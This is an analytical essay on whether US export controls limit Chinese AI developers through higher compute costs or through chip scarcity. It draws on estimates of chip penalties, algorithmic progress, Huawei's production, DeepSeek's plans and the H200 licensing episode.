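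Some of Kumar's savings reduce the penalty itself, because electricity and buildings are part of the cost of computing. Halving the price of electricity would reduce IFP's H200 penalty from 1.45 to about 1.4. Kumar also suggested that the benefits of state-of-the-art models were levelling off, which would make access to the best chips less important. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities doesn't support this. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the highest score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

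### What governments fear

Governments restrict AI chips to prevent several outcomes, and these need very different amounts of computing.

**Frontier training** needs the most compute, and the amount is growing. Belfield considered a run of 2×10^29 FLOP possible by 2030. At IFP's 2025 rental prices, that run would cost about $160 billion on B300s and $520 billion on V100s. To finish it in 90 days, the V100 servers would draw 225 GW. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion in 2026. For a run this large, a threefold cost penalty could be more than any company or state would pay.

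An individual **cyberattack** can be cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 in tests that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026. No public model completed the whole attack. A penalty of 5, the top of IFP's range for large models on H200s, would raise the cost of an attempt to about £325, which would not deter a criminal group hoping to steal millions.

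Better models may matter more to an attacker than cheaper chips. British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, on a simulated corporate network in July 2026. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten with their safeguards switched off. An attacker using Kimi K3 would therefore need six or seven times as many attempts per success, a larger increase than most older chips add to the cost of inference.

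A very large fleet of agents uses enough computing for the extra cost of older chips to matter. In SemiAnalysis' tests, H200s running a slightly older Kimi model generated 29 tokens a second per user at about 40 cents per million tokens. An agent that wrote continuously at that speed, and read eight tokens for each one it wrote, would process about 8 billion tokens a year. If the price applies to every token read and written, that would cost about $3,300 a year. A fleet of 100,000 such agents would cost $330 million a year and need about 31,000 H200s. If the price applies only to tokens written, the fleet's cost and the number of chips it needs are both about a ninth as large. Blackwell chips using FP4 could do the same work for roughly a third of the cost.

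A state could afford such a fleet, but it might struggle to find spare chips. Emberson and Sevilla estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. A developer who assigns 300,000 H200s to a million agents cannot use them for training or for paying customers.

**Military uses** differ in how much computing they need. Kumar argues that many security applications, such as facial recognition, logistics and robotics, need much simpler models than the frontier ones, and that China can build and run these models on its own chips. They cost little to run, so a military could easily pay the extra cost of using older chips. That extra cost would matter more to a military that needed a frontier model or wanted to run large models at great scale.

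**Small biological models** are the hardest to control by raising costs. At 10^23 FLOP, the threshold in Biden's order, moving from B300s to V100s adds less than $200,000 to the cost. That could stop a group with very little money, but not a company, a university or a state. A patient developer could do the same training on four V100 servers in about two years, and controls on large clusters would not affect such a project.

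### The penalty as a delay

When a developer can pay the higher cost, the penalty still slows it down. Suppose two developers spend the same amount, but one pays *k* times as much for each operation. It then has 1/*k* of its competitor's compute. If the leading developers' compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the restricted developer has as much today as they had this long ago:

delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

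If compute grows fivefold a year, a penalty of 10 therefore causes a delay of 2.30 ÷ 1.61, or 1.43 years. The table also includes growth rates of fourfold and sixfold a year, the ends of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval, and a much slower rate.

| Yearly growth in the leaders' compute | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7 months | 19 months | 40 months |
| 4× | 4 months | 10 months | 20 months |
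| 5× | 3 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| 6× | 3 months | 7 months | 15 months |

The delay is shorter when the leaders' compute is growing quickly, because they had much less of it only a few months earlier. If growth slowed, the same penalty would set the restricted developer back by years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fivefold annual growth until 2030 would allow about 3,000 times as much training compute as today, so a small change in the rate would make a large difference by then.

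The formula assumes equal budgets. If a developer also spends only a third as much as the leaders, its effective penalty is three times as high. The formula also assumes that the developer can buy as many old chips as it wants and use them as efficiently as its competitors use new ones. To reach the leaders' current level after the delay, the developer has to keep increasing its compute at their rate.

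The same formula can convert a shortage of chips into a delay. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power in 2026 as China. If the total compute available for training differed by the same factor, the delay would be 23 to 29 months. With unlimited H200s at a 50% premium, the delay would be only three months.

A delay in compute does not cause an equal delay in capability, because a restricted developer can use the latest training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks. They modelled a model's score as:

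capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + quality of methods

With the same methods, a penalty of 10 lowers the score by 0.168 × 2.30, or 0.39. That is about the gap between GPT-5, which scored 2.65, and OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1, which scored 2.28. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year, so the restricted developer would be roughly eight months behind in capability, half as long as its delay in compute. A penalty of 1.5 would set the developer back only about six weeks.

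These conversions are rough. The 0.168 comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, with values from 0.12 to 0.20, and a benchmark score does not measure everything a government might worry about.

### How better methods erode the penalty

The claim that no cheaper method exists is probably the weakest premise in the argument. Better algorithms and data keep reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability, which researchers usually call algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *s* each year, better methods cancel a penalty of *k* after ln(*k*) ÷ ln(*s*) years. The developer can then reach that capability on its old chips for what it would have cost on new ones at the start.

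Nobody knows *s* with much precision. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates whose uncertainty ranges run from 1.1 to 300. Its best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6, and their results range from 1 to 50 depending on the Llama family they use. An older estimate from Epoch AI, cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is that the required compute halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as guessing in 2025 that *s* was about 4.

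The highest central estimate here comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's article *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls as later models are developed. That is the relevant measure for a developer who is behind, but it includes the benefit of learning from stronger models. A commenter on the article considered 60× per year too high for several reasons, but 3× too low.

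| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Penalty of 1.5 cancelled after | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older estimate | 2.8× | 5 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 3 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 1 month | 3 months | 7 months |

Falling compute requirements greatly reduce the cost of reaching a fixed dangerous capability. Suppose that training a model to give useful help with building a weapon takes 5×10^26 FLOP today. The training run would cost about $1.3 billion on V100s. If the required compute fell tenfold a year, the cost would be $130 million after one year and $1.3 million after three. If it fell 2.8-fold a year, the cost would still be about $60 million after three years. Export controls could therefore keep a given capability from poorer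 actors for a while, but the cost would eventually fall within their budgets.

Better methods do not help a developer catch up with the leaders, because the leaders use them too. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute still has a tenth after everyone becomes more efficient. The cost penalty of older chips may even matter more if the best methods work better at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found evidence of this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP.

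On this account, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from developers using a few good methods at ever larger scales, so a developer short of compute would gain less. At 10^23 FLOP, its algorithmic progress would be only 2.2-fold a year, which would take almost three years to cancel a tenfold penalty. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 2.2-fold figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

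Inventing new methods also takes compute. A preprint described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A restricted developer might therefore have to wait for others to invent such methods. But it can copy them once they are public, and it can run many small experiments on old chips.

A follower can save even more through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. That is a 33-fold saving, more than three times the largest penalty for V100s. However, DistilBERT is small by current standards. Distillation also requires access to a stronger model, so it helps a developer catch up more than take the lead.

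The cost of using models has fallen quickly as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A developer restricted to old hardware would not get all of that decline, because part of it came from better chips. The study attributes about a threefold yearly improvement to algorithms. At that rate, better algorithms would offset a fivefold increase in inference cost in about a year and a half.

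### When the penalty keeps growing

So far, *k* has been a fixed number, as if the restricted actor always stayed the same distance behind. An actor that can never buy anything newer than today's chips faces a growing penalty. Speed per dollar for Nvidia's chips has doubled about every two years, so after *t* years the cost of chips for the same computation compares as follows:

penalty = starting penalty × 2^(t ÷ 2)

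An actor that starts level with its competitors has a penalty of 2 after two years, 5.7 after five and 32 after ten. The penalty reaches 100 after about 13 years, or about a year earlier if it starts at 1.5. These figures assume that old chips keep their launch price, and they exclude the cost of extra electricity and space.

The penalty for using older chips may grow faster for running AI agents than for training, because the newest systems have improved more at running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

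Even a penalty of 100 would mean a delay of less than three years if the leaders' compute keeps growing fivefold a year. But that growth cannot last long enough for this to be a useful forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training rises 3.5-fold a year, and 13 years at that rate would multiply that cost by about 12 million. If spending stopped growing and compute rose only as fast as chips improved, each year without new chips would add a full year to the delay.

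An actor that could not get new chips would also run short of working ones. Only 4% to 15% of its original chips would still work after 13 years if they failed at the rate BLOOM's developers recorded and were not repaired.

A country that can make its own chips can keep improving them, even if its factories stay behind. If its chips gained 20% in speed per dollar each year, compared with Nvidia's 41%, the penalty would double about every four years and take almost 30 years to reach 100.

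## Cost or scarcity as the limit on Chinese developers

A shortage of chips can hold a developer back for much longer than high prices can. China is the main test of whether scarcity or cost matters more, because the US has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. China's leading companies also have the engineers, the electricity and often the money to use any chips they can get.

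One explanation is that the controls work by making each computation more expensive. The other is that they limit how many chips of any kind Chinese companies can get. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| | If cost is the limit | If scarcity is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Companies buy as many older chips as their budgets allow | Companies have money that they cannot turn into chips |
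| Prices in China | Close to prices elsewhere, plus tariffs | Far above prices elsewhere, with rationing |
| Model quality | About 1.5 to 4 months behind, at equal budgets | About 11 to 14 months behind |

The last row uses the relation between compute and capability that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. The cost column assumes a penalty of 1.5 to 3. The scarcity column uses IFP's estimate that, without exports or smuggling, the American advantage in new computing power for 2026 would be 21- to 49-fold.

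Chinese companies also have smaller budgets. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), puts American cloud companies' spending on AI data centres at seven times that of their Chinese competitors. He cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio will reach nine by 2027. If a company spends a seventh as much and pays 1.5 to 3 times as much for each computation, the gap in computing power is:

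compute gap = spending gap × cost penalty = 7 × (1.5 to 3) = 10.5 to 21

That reaches the bottom of IFP's range even without a chip shortage. The dispute therefore depends largely on why Chinese companies spend so little. McGuire says they cannot buy enough AI chips to fill more data centres. If he is right, scarcity causes most of the spending gap.

State money could close only part of the gap. The $15 billion in subsidies that IFP assumed for H200 purchases is about 2% of what the largest cloud companies are spending on AI in 2026. China has spent much more on making its own chips. Asia Society puts the total since 2014 at hundreds of billions of dollars, with billions lost to waste and fraud.

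### How many chips China can make

IFP expected China's output of AI computing power in 2026 to be 1% to 2% of American output. According to Hudson Institute, this estimate is based on output equivalent to 6.89 million B300s for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. Other analysts expect Huawei to make many more chips but still put its share of computing power in the low single digits of percent.

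| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| IFP | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 1–2% of US output |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia's output |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia's output |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Under 4% of Nvidia's output |
| Epoch AI, chips with Chinese-made fast memory only | 240,000 chips | About 0.5% of Nvidia's output |

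Epoch AI puts the computing power of Huawei's 1.5 million chips at 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. IFP's range is equivalent to about 140,000 to 360,000 H100s in FP8. The estimates differ mostly because they count different chips. IFP based its estimate on China's capacity to make processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that most AI chips use. Epoch AI also counts 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory, and 430,000 Ascend 910Cs that depend on foreign memory. Without these chips, its total would be about 160,000 H100s, near the bottom of IFP's range.

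Counting chips instead of computing power makes China look stronger. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship a combined 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025, and to reach about 13% of the global market. McGuire's high case for 2025 was 800,000 Huawei chips, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. McGuire was too cautious about the number of chips, but his conclusion still holds because even his high case gave Huawei only 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

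Analysts disagree about what holds production back. TrendForce points to low yields at SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, and estimates that only about 20% of the chips from its two newest processes are usable. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* gives a similar yield for Cambricon, a Chinese competitor of Huawei. SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three months for similar chips, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

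SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about die production, calculating that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all of its advanced capacity to them. Those dies would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI identifies as the tightest limit. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun to produce HBM in volume. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

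Low yields also raise the cost of each chip, but this matters less than having fewer chips to sell. Asia Society reports that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of the yield. If the extra cost is per wafer, a working die costs more than four times as much. Huawei can absorb this because the silicon is a small part of an AI chip's selling price.

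Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, will cost about $20,000, compared with about $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar in FP4 and about 2.3 times as much in FP8, while memory bandwidth per dollar is the same. Judging by specifications alone, a developer who could buy unlimited 950DTs would face a cost penalty not much worse than with H200s, though Huawei's less mature software would raise it. But Huawei will make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and many companies want them.

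The main limit may shift from scarcity toward cost by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Chinese suppliers in usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Chinese companies would then find chips easier to get, but each chip would be further behind Nvidia's. Even with a very optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production, Huawei could make only 12% to 18% as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia makes in 2028.

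### What Chinese developers did

DeepSeek trained its V3 model cheaply on legally exported chips. According to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, it used 2,048 H800s for almost 2.8 million chip-hours, which works out at about 57 days. DeepSeek put the rental cost at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The controls did little to raise the price of this run, because the H800 differed from the H100 mainly in its slower links between chips, which DeepSeek's engineers had to work around.

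IFP suspects that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, which it could buy in quantity at the time. If so, Tencent accepted a much higher cost penalty, because FP8 arithmetic costs about three times as much on an H20 as on an H100.

Replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's has been harder. DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. A buyer can make up for slow chips by using more of them, but using more chips doesn't fix software that keeps a training run from finishing.

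DeepSeek plans to try training on Huawei chips again. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, expects Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) adds that he called the move one of the company's biggest strategic bets. It also cites a calculation by mainland Chinese media that a model with two trillion weights would need 30,000 H100s or H200s, 15,000 B200s, 60,000 Ascend 910Cs or 30,000 Ascend 950s. The calculation doesn't include a training time, so only the ratios between the counts are useful. They imply that a 950 is equal to an H100, although the 950's rated FP8 speed is only about half the H100's.

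McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called a lack of computing power its biggest constraint, including in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. That paper is better evidence than a much-quoted leak from the following summer.

### Four Huawei chips for one from Nvidia

In the leaked transcript, Liang tells investors that four Huawei 950s match one Nvidia GB300. OKDIARIO says the transcript comes from a private meeting on 20 May 2026 and was circulated by Tencent Tech, a Chinese news outlet. The most reliable account of the leak, Feng's (2026) *South China Morning Post* article *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, notes that DeepSeek did not officially confirm the document. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates selected answers, but not the chip comparison.

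The comparison is therefore known only from press accounts of an unconfirmed document. OKDIARIO's *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships* points out that the transcript includes no benchmark, task or number format. The ratio is still plausible, since a B300 is rated at 4.5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and a 950DT at 1.

According to GameStar's *Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab*, Liang said it didn't matter whether Huawei's system cost 50%, 100% or even 200% more than Nvidia's. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, four 950DTs would cost 100% more than one B300, the middle of those three figures. OhmyNews' *엔비디아와 다른 길을 가겠다는 화웨이의 선언* quotes him as saying that the only problem with Chinese chips is production capacity.

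Another of his reported figures helps explain why he could ignore such a large premium. According to OKDIARIO, DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of new equipment in about ten months. If the equipment cost three times as much, recovering the cost at the same prices would take about 30 months, still well within a chip's useful life.

In the same meeting, Liang estimated that a model with 800 billion active weights would need about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s. GameStar reports that Huawei had set aside capacity for only about 16,000 chips for DeepSeek, which is 8% of the 200,000. OKDIARIO reports that DeepSeek claimed to own the equivalent of about 20,000 Hopper-generation chips and to buy all it could find at a reasonable price.

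DeepSeek had the money to buy more chips. It raised 50 billion yuan, or about $7.5 billion, in May 2026, according to Momentum Works. Even at the high prices Chinese buyers paid for H200 servers that autumn, this would buy about 67,000 H200s, more than three times as many chips as DeepSeek said it owned.

Liang also had reasons to stress scarcity. He was asking investors for money, and a shortage of chips is a more flattering explanation for trailing American companies than a shortage of skill. But in Momentum Works' translation, he also attributes a large part of the gap to high-quality data labelling, which he says will take time however much money DeepSeek has.

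Liang put China's overall lag at six to 18 months, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. That lag is longer than a cost penalty of 1.5 to 3 times would cause at equal budgets, and the range includes the 11 to 14 months that IFP's compute gap implies. The match is only suggestive, because smaller budgets would also lengthen the lag and Chinese developers have other sources of computing power.

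### What happened to the H200

The decision to license the H200 could have tested the scarcity explanation, because it offered Chinese companies a good older chip in large numbers. CNAS (2026) calculated that the January rule would let China buy chips from Nvidia and AMD with the computing power of nearly 900,000 H200s, or up to 2.3 million if the administration approved every eligible type. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the lower figure would roughly double the supply that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

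Demand was much higher still. By December 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). The orders were worth about $54 billion. Some buyers may have ordered more than they needed, as often happens in a shortage, but the total does not suggest that the companies could not afford older chips.

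According to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), Nvidia planned to start with 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips. Chinese officials were already considering requiring buyers to purchase domestic chips alongside each H200. In January, customs officers told shipping agents that H200s could not enter China. A source quoted by TradingPedia called this "basically a ban for now".

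The newsletter AI Central reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. According to the newsletter, sales stalled because Washington required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only abroad. In May, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*, the United States had allowed ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none. Beijing also worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through the United States.

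Beijing relaxed its position slightly in the summer. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese chips for inference. Several large internet companies then received about 10,000 each. The reference run takes 90 days on 80,000 H200s, so a company with only 10,000 would need about two years.

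The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, the last before it announced that it had halted these shipments. Financial Express cautions that this sum includes products other than the H200. If it had all been spent on H200s at $27,000 each, it would have bought about 89,000 chips. In November, about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Those 600,000 chips could supply seven clusters large enough for the reference run.

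Beijing had treated a weaker chip, the H20, the same way. Its August 2025 order to stop buying the chip left about 700,000 of them idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. For much of 2026, China was short of H200s largely because its own government kept them out. McGuire argued that the H20 ban was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That explanation is less plausible for the H200, because Beijing restricted it for most of a year after Washington offered it.

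CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. The global shortage explains part of the increase, since H200 rental prices elsewhere rose 160% between January and October.

The price of smuggled Blackwell servers is a clearer sign of scarcity within China. Sellers on the mainland asked more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for one, between five and six times the roughly $530,000 that a legal buyer elsewhere would pay. The $530,000 estimate uses Epoch AI's price of $40,000 per B300 and assumes that the rest of the server makes up its usual share of the cost.

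Scarcity can in this way turn into a cost penalty. At $300,000 for an H200 server and $530,000 for a B300 server, IFP's method gives the H200 its usual penalty of 1.5. At $900,000, the penalty rises to 3.3:

2.25 × (0.71 × 900 ÷ 530 + 0.19 + 0.10 × 0.68) = 3.3

A Chinese developer who buys H200s at mainland prices therefore pays more than three times as much as an American who buys B300s, although the H200 itself has not changed. A penalty calculated from world prices understates what Chinese developers pay, and part of the mainland price results from import limits that Beijing could lift.

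### Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Chinese developers have also used chips that US rules were meant to deny them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, but they do not show how many chips the developers used or where the chips were.

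Estimates of smuggling are rough. Asia Society cites a US indictment involving the server maker Supermicro that concerns $2.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory could supply 80,000 Ascend chips in 2026, but calls the figure highly speculative. It also calculates that if in 2028 Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. That memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte.

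Computing power rented abroad may be the larger source. The investment bank Jefferies, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), forecast that the November rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. If all of that revenue would have come from B300s at $40,000 each, the lost sales would amount to 1.1 to 1.6 million chips. Those chips would have roughly three to four times the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

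The true amount is probably smaller, because Nvidia's revenue includes network equipment and the rule also affects buyers who do not serve Chinese customers. Nvidia expects no overall loss of revenue, since other customers are waiting for its chips. Even so, the forecast suggests that IFP's ratio of 21 to 49 overstated the shortage Chinese developers faced before November. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express.

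### Friction, quantity or self-reliance

Asia Society published a strong case that export controls are useful because they slow Chinese companies down. It accepts that these companies can build good models with fewer and weaker chips, but argues that serving those models to customers around the world takes much more computing power. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, had to limit new sign-ups for its coding service to 20% of the previous daily number after demand overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service also often slows down. The controls will have achieved something if American companies can win customers while Chinese companies are short of computing power, even if China catches up later.

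Zhipu's limit is better evidence for scarcity than for cost. If chips were expensive but easy to get, a company would normally raise its prices and buy more chips, but Zhipu turned customers away. However, American AI companies have also run short of chips, and a sudden rise in demand can overload any service for a few weeks.

IFP and McGuire argue that quantity is decisive. Chinese factories cannot meet demand at home, so an imported chip adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip. IFP calculated that unlimited H200 exports would shrink the American advantage from 21–49 times to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and the use of FP4. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026, about three times as many as the January rule would probably allow, would give China more computing power than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. He also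 calculated that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

These estimates show why cheap older chips would help China so much, but they do not show that every further cut in supply harms Chinese models in proportion. Liang puts Chinese developers six to 18 months behind the leaders, although they have only a small fraction of the leaders' computing power. Capability rises only with the logarithm of compute, and better methods spread quickly.

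Nvidia takes nearly the opposite position. Its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* reports that he also claimed China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in this argument, but the Trump administration accepted part of it. Officials concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

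Several developments support Nvidia's view. Chinese AI chip shipments more than doubled in 2026, according to DIGITIMES, and AI Central reports that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity that year. Chinese developers are also writing software that depends less on Nvidia. OhmyNews describes TileLang, a programming language from Peking University that works on several makers' chips. A key routine that took more than 500 lines in Nvidia's system takes about 80 in TileLang and has run on Huawei chips since the day it was released. DeepSeek's method for skipping less important parts of a text reportedly makes training up to nine times as fast.

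In Momentum Works' translation, Liang says that Chinese developers may have a lasting cost advantage because American companies have never been forced to economise. A shortage could also help Huawei, according to Epoch AI, because developers who have no alternative find the faults in its software, and Huawei can use what they learn to improve its next chips.

The objection is that most of these gains are small or available to everyone. Methods that need less computing also run on Nvidia's chips. China began its campaign for self-sufficiency eight years before the 2022 controls, as Asia Society points out, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. Controls on chipmaking machines also limit how much Huawei can improve its chips. Huawei plans to get round them mainly by stacking layers of circuits, but Epoch AI does not expect such an AI chip from Huawei before 2030.

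Nvidia's argument and the scarcity argument could both be right, over different periods. Controls may leave China with much less computing power in the 2020s but a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Whether that would be good for the United States overall depends on how valuable a lead of a few years is, which can't be determined from production figures.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

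The most useful test of whether cost or scarcity is the limit would be for Beijing to admit the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Their combined computing power is about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. If scarcity is the limit, server prices in China should fall, companies should lift restrictions on their services, and developers should begin much larger training runs within months. If cost or a lack of customers is the limit, many of the chips would remain unsold.

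Idle chips in Chinese data centres would also be evidence against scarcity as the limit. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted in November 2025 that the world would have too much computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). But Chinese companies have since ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, for over $35 billion, according to CNA. If those cards arrive, China could have plenty of weak chips, and the penalty for using them would matter more than it does now.

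The same orders are some evidence against the claim that controls have already made China self-reliant, because buyers with a choice still spent heavily on Nvidia's products. A stronger test would be whether Chinese companies kept buying Huawei chips after both governments had lifted their limits. The H200 decision could have provided that test, but Beijing's restrictions protected Huawei from competition.

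Huawei's production in 2027 will test the estimates of memory supply. If Epoch AI is right about the foreign stockpile, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese and smuggled HBM, or on slower memory. Large shipments of chips with HBM would mean analysts have underestimated CXMT's output or the amount of smuggling.

DeepSeek's next attempt to train on Huawei chips will also help show what limits Chinese developers. If Huawei delivers tens of thousands of 950DTs and the run succeeds, the main remaining handicap will be the cost of using four chips instead of one. If the chips arrive but the run fails, software is a limit separate from the price and number of chips. If Huawei cannot deliver them, DeepSeek will still be short of chips that its founder was reportedly willing to buy at three times Nvidia's price.
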